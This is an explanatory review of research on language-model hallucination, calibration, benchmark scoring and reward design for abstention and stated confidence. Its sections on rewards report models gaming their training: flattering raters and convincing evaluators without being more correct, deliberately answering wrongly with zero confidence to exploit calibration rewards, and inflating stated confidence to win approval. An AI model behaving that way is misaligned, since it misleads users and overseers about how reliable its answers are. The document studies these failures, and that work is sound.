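This calibration concerns how often a model produces certain texts, not how accurately it states its confidence. A chatbot that replies "10 September, but I'm only 0.3% sure" states its confidence accurately, but the date is almost certainly false. A model that always answers the birthday question with "I don't know" makes no errors. All its replies are then ones that people never gave in the original example, so δ is 1 and the bound is negative, which rules out no error rate. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a well-trained assistant to be poorly calibrated as a generator of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the work for a general audience, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

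Another impossibility proof also depends on the system always answering. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) describes a 2024 theorem by Bastounis and colleagues about systems that reason consistently, meaning that if they answer one wording of a problem correctly, they answer every paraphrase of it correctly. If such a system always answers, it must be wrong infinitely often on some classes of problem, including one within basic arithmetic. It can avoid this only by working out when to say "I don't know". Ravikumar does not apply the theorem directly to today's language models, since there is no claim that they reason this consistently.

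### Facts that appear once

The general bound depends on how often the classifier is wrong. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues can estimate this from the training text. They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and that the training text consists of N examples in which someone answers a question or abstains. The singleton rate, s, is the number of questions that receive an answer exactly once, divided by N. If every question has at least m possible wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99%

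rate of false output ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, m is 364. With a singleton rate s of 20%, a hundred million examples and δ = 0, the lower bound on the error rate is about 18%. With only a million examples, it is about 8%. The popular summary, that a model errs at least as often as the share of facts seen once, therefore holds only for large amounts of text. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is close to s, so nobody could prove a much higher bound.

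The singleton rate matters because of a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a model has read 100 statements of people's birthdays, 80 about a few celebrities and 20 about people who appear once each. Since a fifth of the statements are about people who appear only once, about a fifth of future questions will probably be about people who have not appeared at all. The model cannot know those birthdays, and if it answers as readily as people do in the training text, it will get nearly all of them wrong. The theorem uses the 20 people to estimate how often the model will be asked about someone it has never read about, and doesn't imply that the model forgets those 20.

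*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proved a theorem of this type without questions or abstentions, and the newer version adds both. It still assumes that users ask questions in the same proportions as the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic, but they expect more errors when it doesn't hold. The assumption of randomness seems more restrictive. Birthdays follow no pattern, but someone who doesn't know where a French novelist was born can still guess France with some success. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) that largely support the relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

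### Errors with other causes

The singleton bound is close to zero for country capitals, which appear in text many times, and models rarely get those wrong. Yet models are known for inventing references to books and articles, even though real titles are usually publicised in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. They prove an extreme case of this kind of error for trigram models, an older type that predicted each word from the previous two. After "was completely out of", such a model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", because the pronoun that would settle it came too early in the sentence. If both cases are equally common, the model errs at least half the time.

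Current models also make mistakes about facts they can recall. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote biographies that could describe either of two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the rate of wrong choices ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the two names were the only options. In many of the cases where a model chose wrongly, it answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact on its own. A second test had 500 everyday choices in which the tempting option violated a constraint in the question, and error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Hu and colleagues attribute both kinds of error to associations so frequent in the training text that they override the information in the question.

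A statement's frequency in the training text does more direct harm when the statement is false. Real text repeats many popular mistakes, and a model lowers its loss by predicting those too, but Kalai and colleagues assume training text without errors. Lin and colleagues introduced an early test of this imitation in 2021, in *TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods*. As Ravikumar notes, the test gives credit for truthful replies that don't commit to an answer, so a model can score high on truthfulness without knowing the facts.

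Mistakes that a language model imitates are probably harder to detect than its guesses, because it may well repeat a popular mistake the same way every time. By contrast, when OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for Kalai's birthday, the chatbot gave three different wrong dates, which showed that it was guessing.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training reduces hallucination considerably. Kalai and colleagues argue that some hallucination persists partly because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. On a birthday question, a random date earns 1/365 of a point on average, and a random choice among four options earns a quarter of a point.

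Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, nine of which give virtually no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. An unhelpful reply earns three or four points and a fair reply with factual errors earns five or six, so a model may still do better by guessing.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, got 20.8% wrong and declined the other 63.2%. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and got 76.8% wrong. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but if a correct answer adds a point and an error subtracts one, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini −56.2. They then added an instruction to make a best guess whenever unsure. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction, so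 o4-mini's earlier lead had come from guessing more often.

This comparison shows what the grading favours, but Kalai and colleagues do not measure how much the grading has influenced the models that companies release. OpenAI did release GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on this test. Grading can also affect a model directly when developers use scores as rewards in training. Right-or-wrong rewards can encourage guessing, while rewards that take calibration into account can discourage it.

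A penalty for errors changes the incentive. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L. A guess that is right with probability p has an expected score of

p − L(1 − p)

which is positive only if p exceeds the threshold t = L/(1 + L). The table gives the expected score of a guess at three levels of confidence. Abstaining always scores 0.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Guess at 60% | Guess at 80% | Guess at 95% |
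|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A scorer can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving one point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and none for an error. At a threshold of 75%, a guess made with 60% confidence earns 0.60 points on average, less than the 0.75 points for abstaining.

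Examiners have used penalties like this for a long time, and the mathematics goes back at least to a 1970 paper by Chow. Choosing L is difficult because some errors do more harm than others. An invented meaning for an acronym does little harm, while an overestimate of how many people a lift can carry may be dangerous. A model also can't reliably apply the right threshold unless it is given the penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which include the scoring rules for errors and abstentions in each test question. They recommend doing this in the main benchmarks instead of in separate hallucination tests, which developers can more easily ignore. A single penalty tests only whether the model's confidence is on the right side of one threshold. Testing a range of penalties comes closer to a proper scoring rule, which is a weighted sum over many thresholds.

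### Stated scoring rules on four frontier models

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tried this on the SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, to see whether the scores would give a developer a reason to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. The table shows average scores without and with this check.

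| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Score at L = 1, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Score at L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

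When the prompt didn't state a rule, the check reduced every model's accuracy. For Gemini 3 Pro, the error rate (accuracy minus the score at L = 1) was about 28% without the check and 9% with it. Per 100 questions, the check turned about 19 errors and 10 correct answers into abstentions, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

With stated rules, the check raised every model's score at every penalty Kalai and colleagues tried. But the table also shows that the penalty matters more here than stating it. The check already helped at L = 1 when the models were not told about the penalty. At L = 0, where the stated rule is always to answer, they changed the procedure so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the small gains in accuracy there don't come from less guessing.

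Stating the rule improved the unaided models' scores at L = 1, most of all for Grok 4, which went from 0.02 to 0.22. At L = 3 and L = 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. A score below zero means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at L = 3, and fewer than 90% at L = 9, although the models were instructed to answer only when their confidence was above those levels. The experiment used each model's default settings and one type of question, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold.

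### Whether models apply the threshold

A model that abstains more when the prompt states a scoring rule may be applying the rule, or may only be reacting to the mention of abstention. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried to separate these. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its main tests use 12 versions of four openly available models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the frontier models above. Moon gave them short factual questions with the rule from Kalai and colleagues at several thresholds. In some conditions Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The average abstention rates were:

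| | No rule | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that named abstention as a possible reply raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. With the line, the model already abstained on 93% of questions, so it had little room to abstain more. But in four other models, which abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line, the higher threshold added at most 3.4 points.

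Moon also looked at individual questions. If a model declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure, it shouldn't answer the same question when it needs to be 90% sure. Without the added line, models broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40% for one version. In a further test, the prompt gave the probability that the model's answer was correct, so the model only had to compare that number with the threshold. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

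One alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its answer was true, used questions with known answers to calibrate the probability it gave to "true", and let a program decide whether to show the answer. The method is built so that raising the threshold never increases the number of questions answered. At a threshold of 50%, it answered 46% of the questions and scored clearly better than the added line did. At 75%, Moon could not establish a difference between the two. When the method was calibrated on ordinary trivia and tested on more obscure subjects, it did worse at the 75% threshold than always abstaining.

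Training a 7-billion-parameter model on examples with confidence thresholds of 50% and 90% did not make it follow other thresholds reliably. It answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at the more lenient 30%. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered at 75% from 1% to over 90%. The model had apparently learned to respond to the wording of the prompts more than to apply a rule about confidence. A version trained on four thresholds did answer more questions at lower thresholds, but the same added line also made it answer questions it had previously declined.

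These results don't contradict those of Kalai and colleagues, who found that frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. Moon cites other work in which large models changed how often they abstained in the right direction but didn't follow the rule exactly. For example, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when instructed to answer if it was at least 10% sure.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in how models respond to scoring. The prompt states a score for each outcome, asks the model for its confidence, and adds five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. If the model abstains, a second prompt makes it guess, which reveals whether it withheld a right or a wrong answer. On questions about people and things, many of them obscure, GPT-5 mini with no special instructions answered 97% and got 53% of those wrong. With I-CALM it answered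 56% and got 36% of those wrong. Keeping the same number of its answers, chosen by highest stated confidence, did slightly better, with 32% wrong, but I-CALM did better than this ranking for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and an older 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

In their most informative test, Zong and colleagues varied the payoffs to extremes. They first gave GPT-5 mini 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for abstaining, so answering had the higher expected score only above 70% confidence. The model abstained on 48% of the questions it would have got wrong. When they made the error penalty 100 times as large, which raised the threshold to 99.4%, it abstained on 47% of them. They then restored the original penalty and offered 40 points for abstaining. Abstaining now always scored more than answering, yet the model still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right, while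 withholding 78% of the wrong ones. It clearly responded to the reward for abstaining, but it wasn't calculating expected scores. Moon suggests that whether a prompt rewards abstention at all may matter more than the size of the reward.

### An error penalty on a public leaderboard

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a benchmark that subtracts points for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Its main score runs from −100 to 100. A correct answer adds a point, an error subtracts one and a refusal leaves the score unchanged. This is the case L = 1, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page reports that at its launch in November 2025 only three models scored above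 zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", and the name is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis defines it as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers and measures how many of a model's remaining responses are wrong, rather than refusals or partial answers. A model with 90 correct answers out of 100, 9 wrong and 1 refusal has a rate of 90%, although only 9% of its replies are false. A model with 10 correct, 18 wrong and 72 refusals has a rate of 20%, although it makes twice as many errors. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in late 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the main score with a hallucination rate of 88%. In September 2026, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, whose name suggests it has only about a billion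 parameters. A model that knows little can reach such a rate by refusing nearly every question it can't answer.

Scores have risen quickly. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which lowers most models' scores by dropping questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon still scores 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. The benchmark is also one of nine in the company's main index of model intelligence, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so a penalty for errors now has some influence on a general ranking, much as Kalai and colleagues had urged.

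The published figures allow a rough comparison of the two approaches to uncertainty. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68% and score of 46 imply that about 22% of its replies were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and hallucination rate imply that about 59% of its replies were right, 5% were wrong, and roughly 37% gave no full answer. Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first on accuracy alone, but Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first when each wrong answer loses one point. If each wrong answer lost three points, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 per 100 questions and Claude Fable 5.1 close to zero.

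## Experiments that change what a language model is rewarded for

Changing the reward during training changes the model itself, whereas changing how a test is graded changes only which model looks best. Researchers have trained models with rewards based on raters' approval, correct answers, honest statements of confidence and the outcomes of real events. They then measured how often the models were wrong and whether they were less confident in their wrong answers.

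### How preferences become a reward

The reward model used in RLHF gives each answer a score r, and engineers usually assume that these scores determine which of two answers raters prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Engineers fit the Bradley–Terry model by adjusting the scores it assigns to answers to minimise the logarithmic loss on raters' choices. The model uses only the differences between scores, so the scores can rank answers to one question but cannot be compared across questions, as Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) note in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*.

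The logarithmic loss is strictly proper, so a reward model that fits well accurately estimates how often raters prefer each answer. Because it predicts the raters' choices, its scores can favour a false answer. If 60% of raters prefer a fluent false answer to a hesitant true one, the best-fitting reward model scores the false answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The next stage of training can turn this small preference into a large one. Developers typically maximise the average reward minus a weight β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities have changed from the original model's. The optimal model multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the false answer by about 58. If the original model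 gave the false answer 20% of the time and the true one 80%, the trained model gives the false answer about 94% of the time.

Rewarding a model for correct answers can worsen its calibration. Suppose that, given the information available to a model, answer X is 60% likely to be right and answer Y is 40% likely. Pretraining would train the model to give the answers roughly those probabilities. But always answering X earns the most reward, so training on this reward pushes the model's probability for X towards 100%, even though X is right only 60% of the time.

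### What training for approval does to accuracy and confidence

A language model can show confidence through the probabilities it gives to tokens, through a stated figure such as "80% sure", or through hedging and refusals. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) stress in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can be well calibrated in one of these and badly calibrated in another. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. An ECE of 0.10 means an average gap of ten percentage points.

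OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described how RLHF affected the model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it for a broader pattern, in which base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and feedback training makes their calibration worse, even when accuracy improves. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, published by Sharma and colleagues the same year, traced sycophancy partly to the raters. People and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one.

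Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that RLHF made models better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often, so evaluators' approval became a worse guide to correctness as training went on. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found in 2025 that models trained to sound warmer made more mistakes and were more likely to endorse a user's false belief.

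These studies concern what a model says to a user who has an opinion or a preference. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether training a model to agree also makes its confidence less reliable when the user has expressed neither. The test used Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. During training, a user proposed a wrong answer and asked whether the model agreed. The model gained 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for contradicting the user, and gained 0.2 for a neutral reply. Words such as "definitely" earned it up to half a point more. Sahoo then gave the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions without any proposed answer, and took the probability of its chosen option as its confidence.

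The ECE was 0.097 for the original model and 0.103 after the sycophancy training. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 38% of the time (p = 0.38), so the experiment did not show the "collapse" in the paper's title. Sahoo acknowledges this and suggests that the training was too weak. The original model had corrected the user in two of three sampled cases, and the training had only 750 steps to change that behaviour. A standard statistical correction, fitted on 200 questions with known answers, then reduced the ECE to 0.042 for the sycophantic model and 0.060 for the original. If the training did harm calibration, the harm was small and easy to correct.

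*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compared three training methods on the same data, with clearer results. Each method started from Qwen3-4B and used seven tasks, including reading comprehension, trivia and school mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the logarithmic loss on example answers. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen label or, for open questions, to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. Discrimination is again the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

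| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude in their abstract that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but calibration error fell under both, and only DPO reduced discrimination. They attribute the lower error to accuracy rising closer to the model's high confidence. Supervised training improved calibration far more than either method. The original model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment cannot show how much damage such training does to a model that has not had it before.

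Supervised training also made the model's confidence more useful for deciding when to search for documents. Xie and colleagues let the model search whenever its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. The original model's confidence was almost always near 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 10% to 90% raised its search rate only from 25% to about 31%. After training, the same change raised the rate from under 2% to over 83%. At a threshold of 70%, the trained model searched on 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from searching every time. However, the training covered all seven test tasks, including the question about whether an answer was correct, so these results don't show whether the calibration would carry over to an unfamiliar task.

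### Rewards for honest confidence

Instead of repairing confidence afterwards, developers can make it part of the reward. The formula for doing so matters a great deal. Sahoo proposes penalising the absolute gap between confidence and correctness, where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model's confidence is c, the expected reward is

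−p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c = −p + (2p − 1)c

This is linear in c, so the model does best by claiming 100% when p is above one half and 0% when it is below. The penalty is the same as absolute error, so it rewards the exaggeration it was meant to discourage.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the Brier loss instead. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

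R = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is again 1 or 0. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero only when the model reports q = p. The first grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Without the correctness term, the reward would be the Brier loss alone. A model that honestly reports its probability p of being right would then have an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is highest when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. On a hard question, a model could therefore get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They worked out which rewards allow it and trained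 small models on several of them.

The table gives the expected reward for an honest answer at three levels of knowledge. A deliberate error with confidence close to zero earns about 0 under every rule, so wherever an entry is negative, the model would earn more by giving a wrong answer on purpose. The last column gives the accuracy on the hardest group of questions when Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on questions about supplied documents, some of which they had removed.

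| Reward | 30% likely to be right | 60% | 90% | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 21.0% |
| Correctness − Brier loss | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 20.3% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier loss | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 9.6% |
| Correctness − logarithmic loss | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 | 2.0% |
| Brier loss alone (negative) | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 | 0.0% |

The results follow the theory closely. Sabotage becomes worthwhile below 50% confidence with the doubled Brier loss and below about 65% with the logarithmic loss. Accuracy on the easiest questions fell much less with the doubled Brier loss, from 63% to 53%, which suggests that the model was giving up mainly on the questions it was least likely to get right. Near the end of training, it sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

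Whether a calibration penalty will reduce accuracy is hard to predict from one dataset. On one set of mathematics problems, doubling the Brier loss left accuracy almost unchanged. On another, it reduced accuracy from between 39% and 53%, depending on the difficulty, to practically zero. Damani and colleagues had earlier seen a similar collapse in a toy task, where the model trained with a logarithmic term gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time. Its measured calibration was perfect and its accuracy was zero, while the model trained with the Brier loss reached 34.4% accuracy with an expected calibration error of 0.02. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the Brier loss being bounded. The calibration penalty also has to be small enough compared with the reward for being right, since the doubled Brier loss is bounded too and still reduced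 accuracy to practically zero on the second set of mathematics problems.

Tan and colleagues also connect this reward to the penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. Under a confidence threshold of t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A grader could score the same answer at every threshold between 0 and 1. A model that states a confidence of 70% would count as answering at thresholds below 70% and as abstaining at higher ones. For a stated confidence of c, weighting each score by 2(1 − t) and adding them up gives 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is Damani and colleagues' reward. The model can therefore state its confidence once instead of deciding separately at each threshold whether to answer.

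Other weights also reward honesty but penalise some mistakes more than others. Tan and colleagues arranged such rewards by whether they penalise slight overconfidence or slight underconfidence more. Across most of their experiments with three models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, the models tended to err in the direction that was penalised less. The reward for correctness alone, which ignores confidence, left the models most overconfident. The Brier version left them well calibrated on mathematics, with accuracy close to that of ordinary training.

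Training can still go badly with a reward that, in theory, gives no incentive for sabotage. With one such reward, at the underconfident end of the range, accuracy on the easier problems of one mathematics set was 33%, compared with 53% when only correctness was rewarded. These experiments also tested models mainly on new questions from the datasets used for training, so they provide little evidence about performance on unfamiliar subjects. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the method by keeping the same reward and also using the confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

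Adding a calibration term to a reward for approval does not make the combination honest. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study a system that needs permission to act and is more likely to get it when it reports higher confidence. Let the calibration term have weight C and the approval term weight A. In the simplest case, where approval rises in proportion to the stated confidence r, the system maximises

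−C(r − p)² + A r

Suppose a system's reward gives weight C to calibration and weight A to approval, and approval rises linearly with stated confidence. A system that believes a claim has probability p then maximises its expected reward by reporting p + A/(2C). If calibration has five times the weight of approval, a system that is 60% sure will say 70%. A sharp cut-off can also reward exaggeration. If a supervisor approves any action with a stated confidence of at least 80%, a system that is 60% sure adds only (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 to its expected Brier loss by claiming 80%, so it will exaggerate if approval is worth more than that.

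The result is also relevant to ordinary chatbots. If raters like confident replies, a reward that combines their approval with a Brier term will favour somewhat overconfident replies. Giving the Brier term more weight reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Lovén and colleagues suggest having confidence reported by a separate system whose reward doesn't depend on the decision.

### A reward for saying "I don't know"

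In *TruthRL* (2026), Wei, Yang and colleagues used a simpler reward that leaves out stated confidence. The model gets 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, the same rule as the penalty L = 1 for benchmarks. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark, both with and without documents retrieved by a search.

The method compares the model's sampled answers to the same question. If some are wrong and the rest are "I don't know", the abstentions score above average and become more likely. If one answer is correct, it raises the average and abstentions become less likely. A two-way reward gives −1 to errors and abstentions alike, so when no answer is correct, the model learns nothing about when to abstain. Wei and colleagues found that abstentions soon almost disappeared under this reward.

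In the paper's main example, Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents, training with the three-way reward cut wrong answers from 43.5% of questions to 19.4% and raised correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. The two-way reward produced more correct answers, 60.3%, but also 39.5% wrong answers. The three-way reward therefore led to about 4 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than the two-way reward, and about 20 fewer wrong ones.

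Wei and colleagues also changed the reward for abstaining, which shifts how confident a model must be for answering to have the higher expected reward. A model that is right with probability p gets an average reward of 2p − 1 for answering, so if the reward for abstaining is a, answering is better only when p is above (1 + a)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Share of given answers that were right |
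|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 68% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 76% |

The trained models became more cautious as the threshold rose. That is encouraging, because models in Moon's experiments mostly ignored thresholds in their instructions. But each trained model learned one fixed level of caution, so a user who wanted a different level would need a different model. Wei and colleagues recommend the neutral reward based on a score that gives abstentions no credit. If an abstention were worth half a point, the model in the last row would score slightly higher, at 51.6 per 100 questions against 49.2.

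The models were trained only on CRAG. Their tendency to abstain carried over well to other datasets, but how accurately they chose when to abstain depended on the task. With retrieved documents, Llama's error rate on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning, fell from 73.0% to 15.9%, while the share it answered correctly rose slightly to 15.0%. It had learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions, but about half of the answers it did give were wrong. On school mathematics, its error rate fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and it rarely abstained.

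### Judges and rubrics as rewards

All these rewards require someone to know the right answer. For open questions, developers increasingly use another language model as a judge, and the trained model then learns to give answers that the judge rates highly.

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested whether a judge that gives calibrated probabilities could replace an answer key. Their judge, a model with about 26 billion parameters built by their company, takes a solution to a mathematics problem and returns the probability that the final answer is correct, without access to the reference answer. They adjusted these probabilities using 1,024 labelled solutions from other models, then used them as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, after 100 training steps.

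| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 72.2% |
| Random reward | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge built on the same base model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Training with the calibrated judge worked as well as training with the answer key, and the random reward shows that training alone did not cause the gain. It is less clear that calibration did. The ordinary judge had about twice the calibration error (0.141 against 0.074), but the models trained with the two judges differed by only 1.3 percentage points, which could be chance. Both calibration errors are for the judges. The experiment rewarded the smaller model for correct answers, but not for accurately estimating how likely it was to be correct.

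The judge was least reliable on problems that the small model usually failed, where it would be most useful. It gave answers to those problems an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. Training on those problems with the judge raised MATH500 accuracy to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% with the answer key, though a single run of each cannot establish that difference. The judge was also overconfident about computer code. Code that it rated more than 90% likely to be correct passed its tests only 74% of the time. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a judge which reads code without running it cannot detect some errors, and that adjusting its probabilities would not supply the missing information.

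In medicine, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria like those in HealthBench. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubric scores fall when an answer contains a medical error, starting with 490 pairs of correct and hallucinated answers to medical questions. Broad criteria such as relevance did little to separate them, and most of the useful information came from criteria that checked a specific fact. With the most detailed rubrics, the correct answer outscored a hard-to-detect hallucination with probability 0.792, counting ties as half. Ties made up 3.6% of the scores. If both figures cover the same pairs, the hallucinated answer scored higher about 19% of the time.

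They then inserted one error at a time into answers that OpenAI's o3 model had written to questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed drug interactions, false reassurance and invented studies. Twelve clinical reviewers examined a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Many such errors left the rubric score unchanged. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored the same as the safe original.

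The weakness comes from writing the rubric before seeing the answer. A physician can list the facts a good answer should include, but not every false statement a model might add. Farrow and colleagues found that adding criteria for known types of error and checking claims against retrieved sources both helped, but both methods also flagged some of the original answers.

Farrow and colleagues did not train any model on these scores. But other developers do use rubrics as rewards, and Farrow and colleagues cite work by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) in which such training made answers more complete but less factually accurate. This is to be expected if each extra statement can satisfy a criterion and most false statements are not penalised. A rubric that is adequate for comparing two existing models may therefore be a poor target for training, since thousands of training steps give a model far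 more opportunity to learn errors the rubric does not penalise.

### Rewards from real events

The answer to a forecasting question, such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates by March, eventually becomes known without a rater or judge having to decide it. If a model is rewarded with a proper score on that outcome, its best strategy is to report the true probability given the available information. Of all the rewards in these experiments, this one is the closest to rewarding the truth about the question asked.

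In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events, and gave it related news headlines. They reported that its forecasts were about as accurate as those of OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, and better calibrated.

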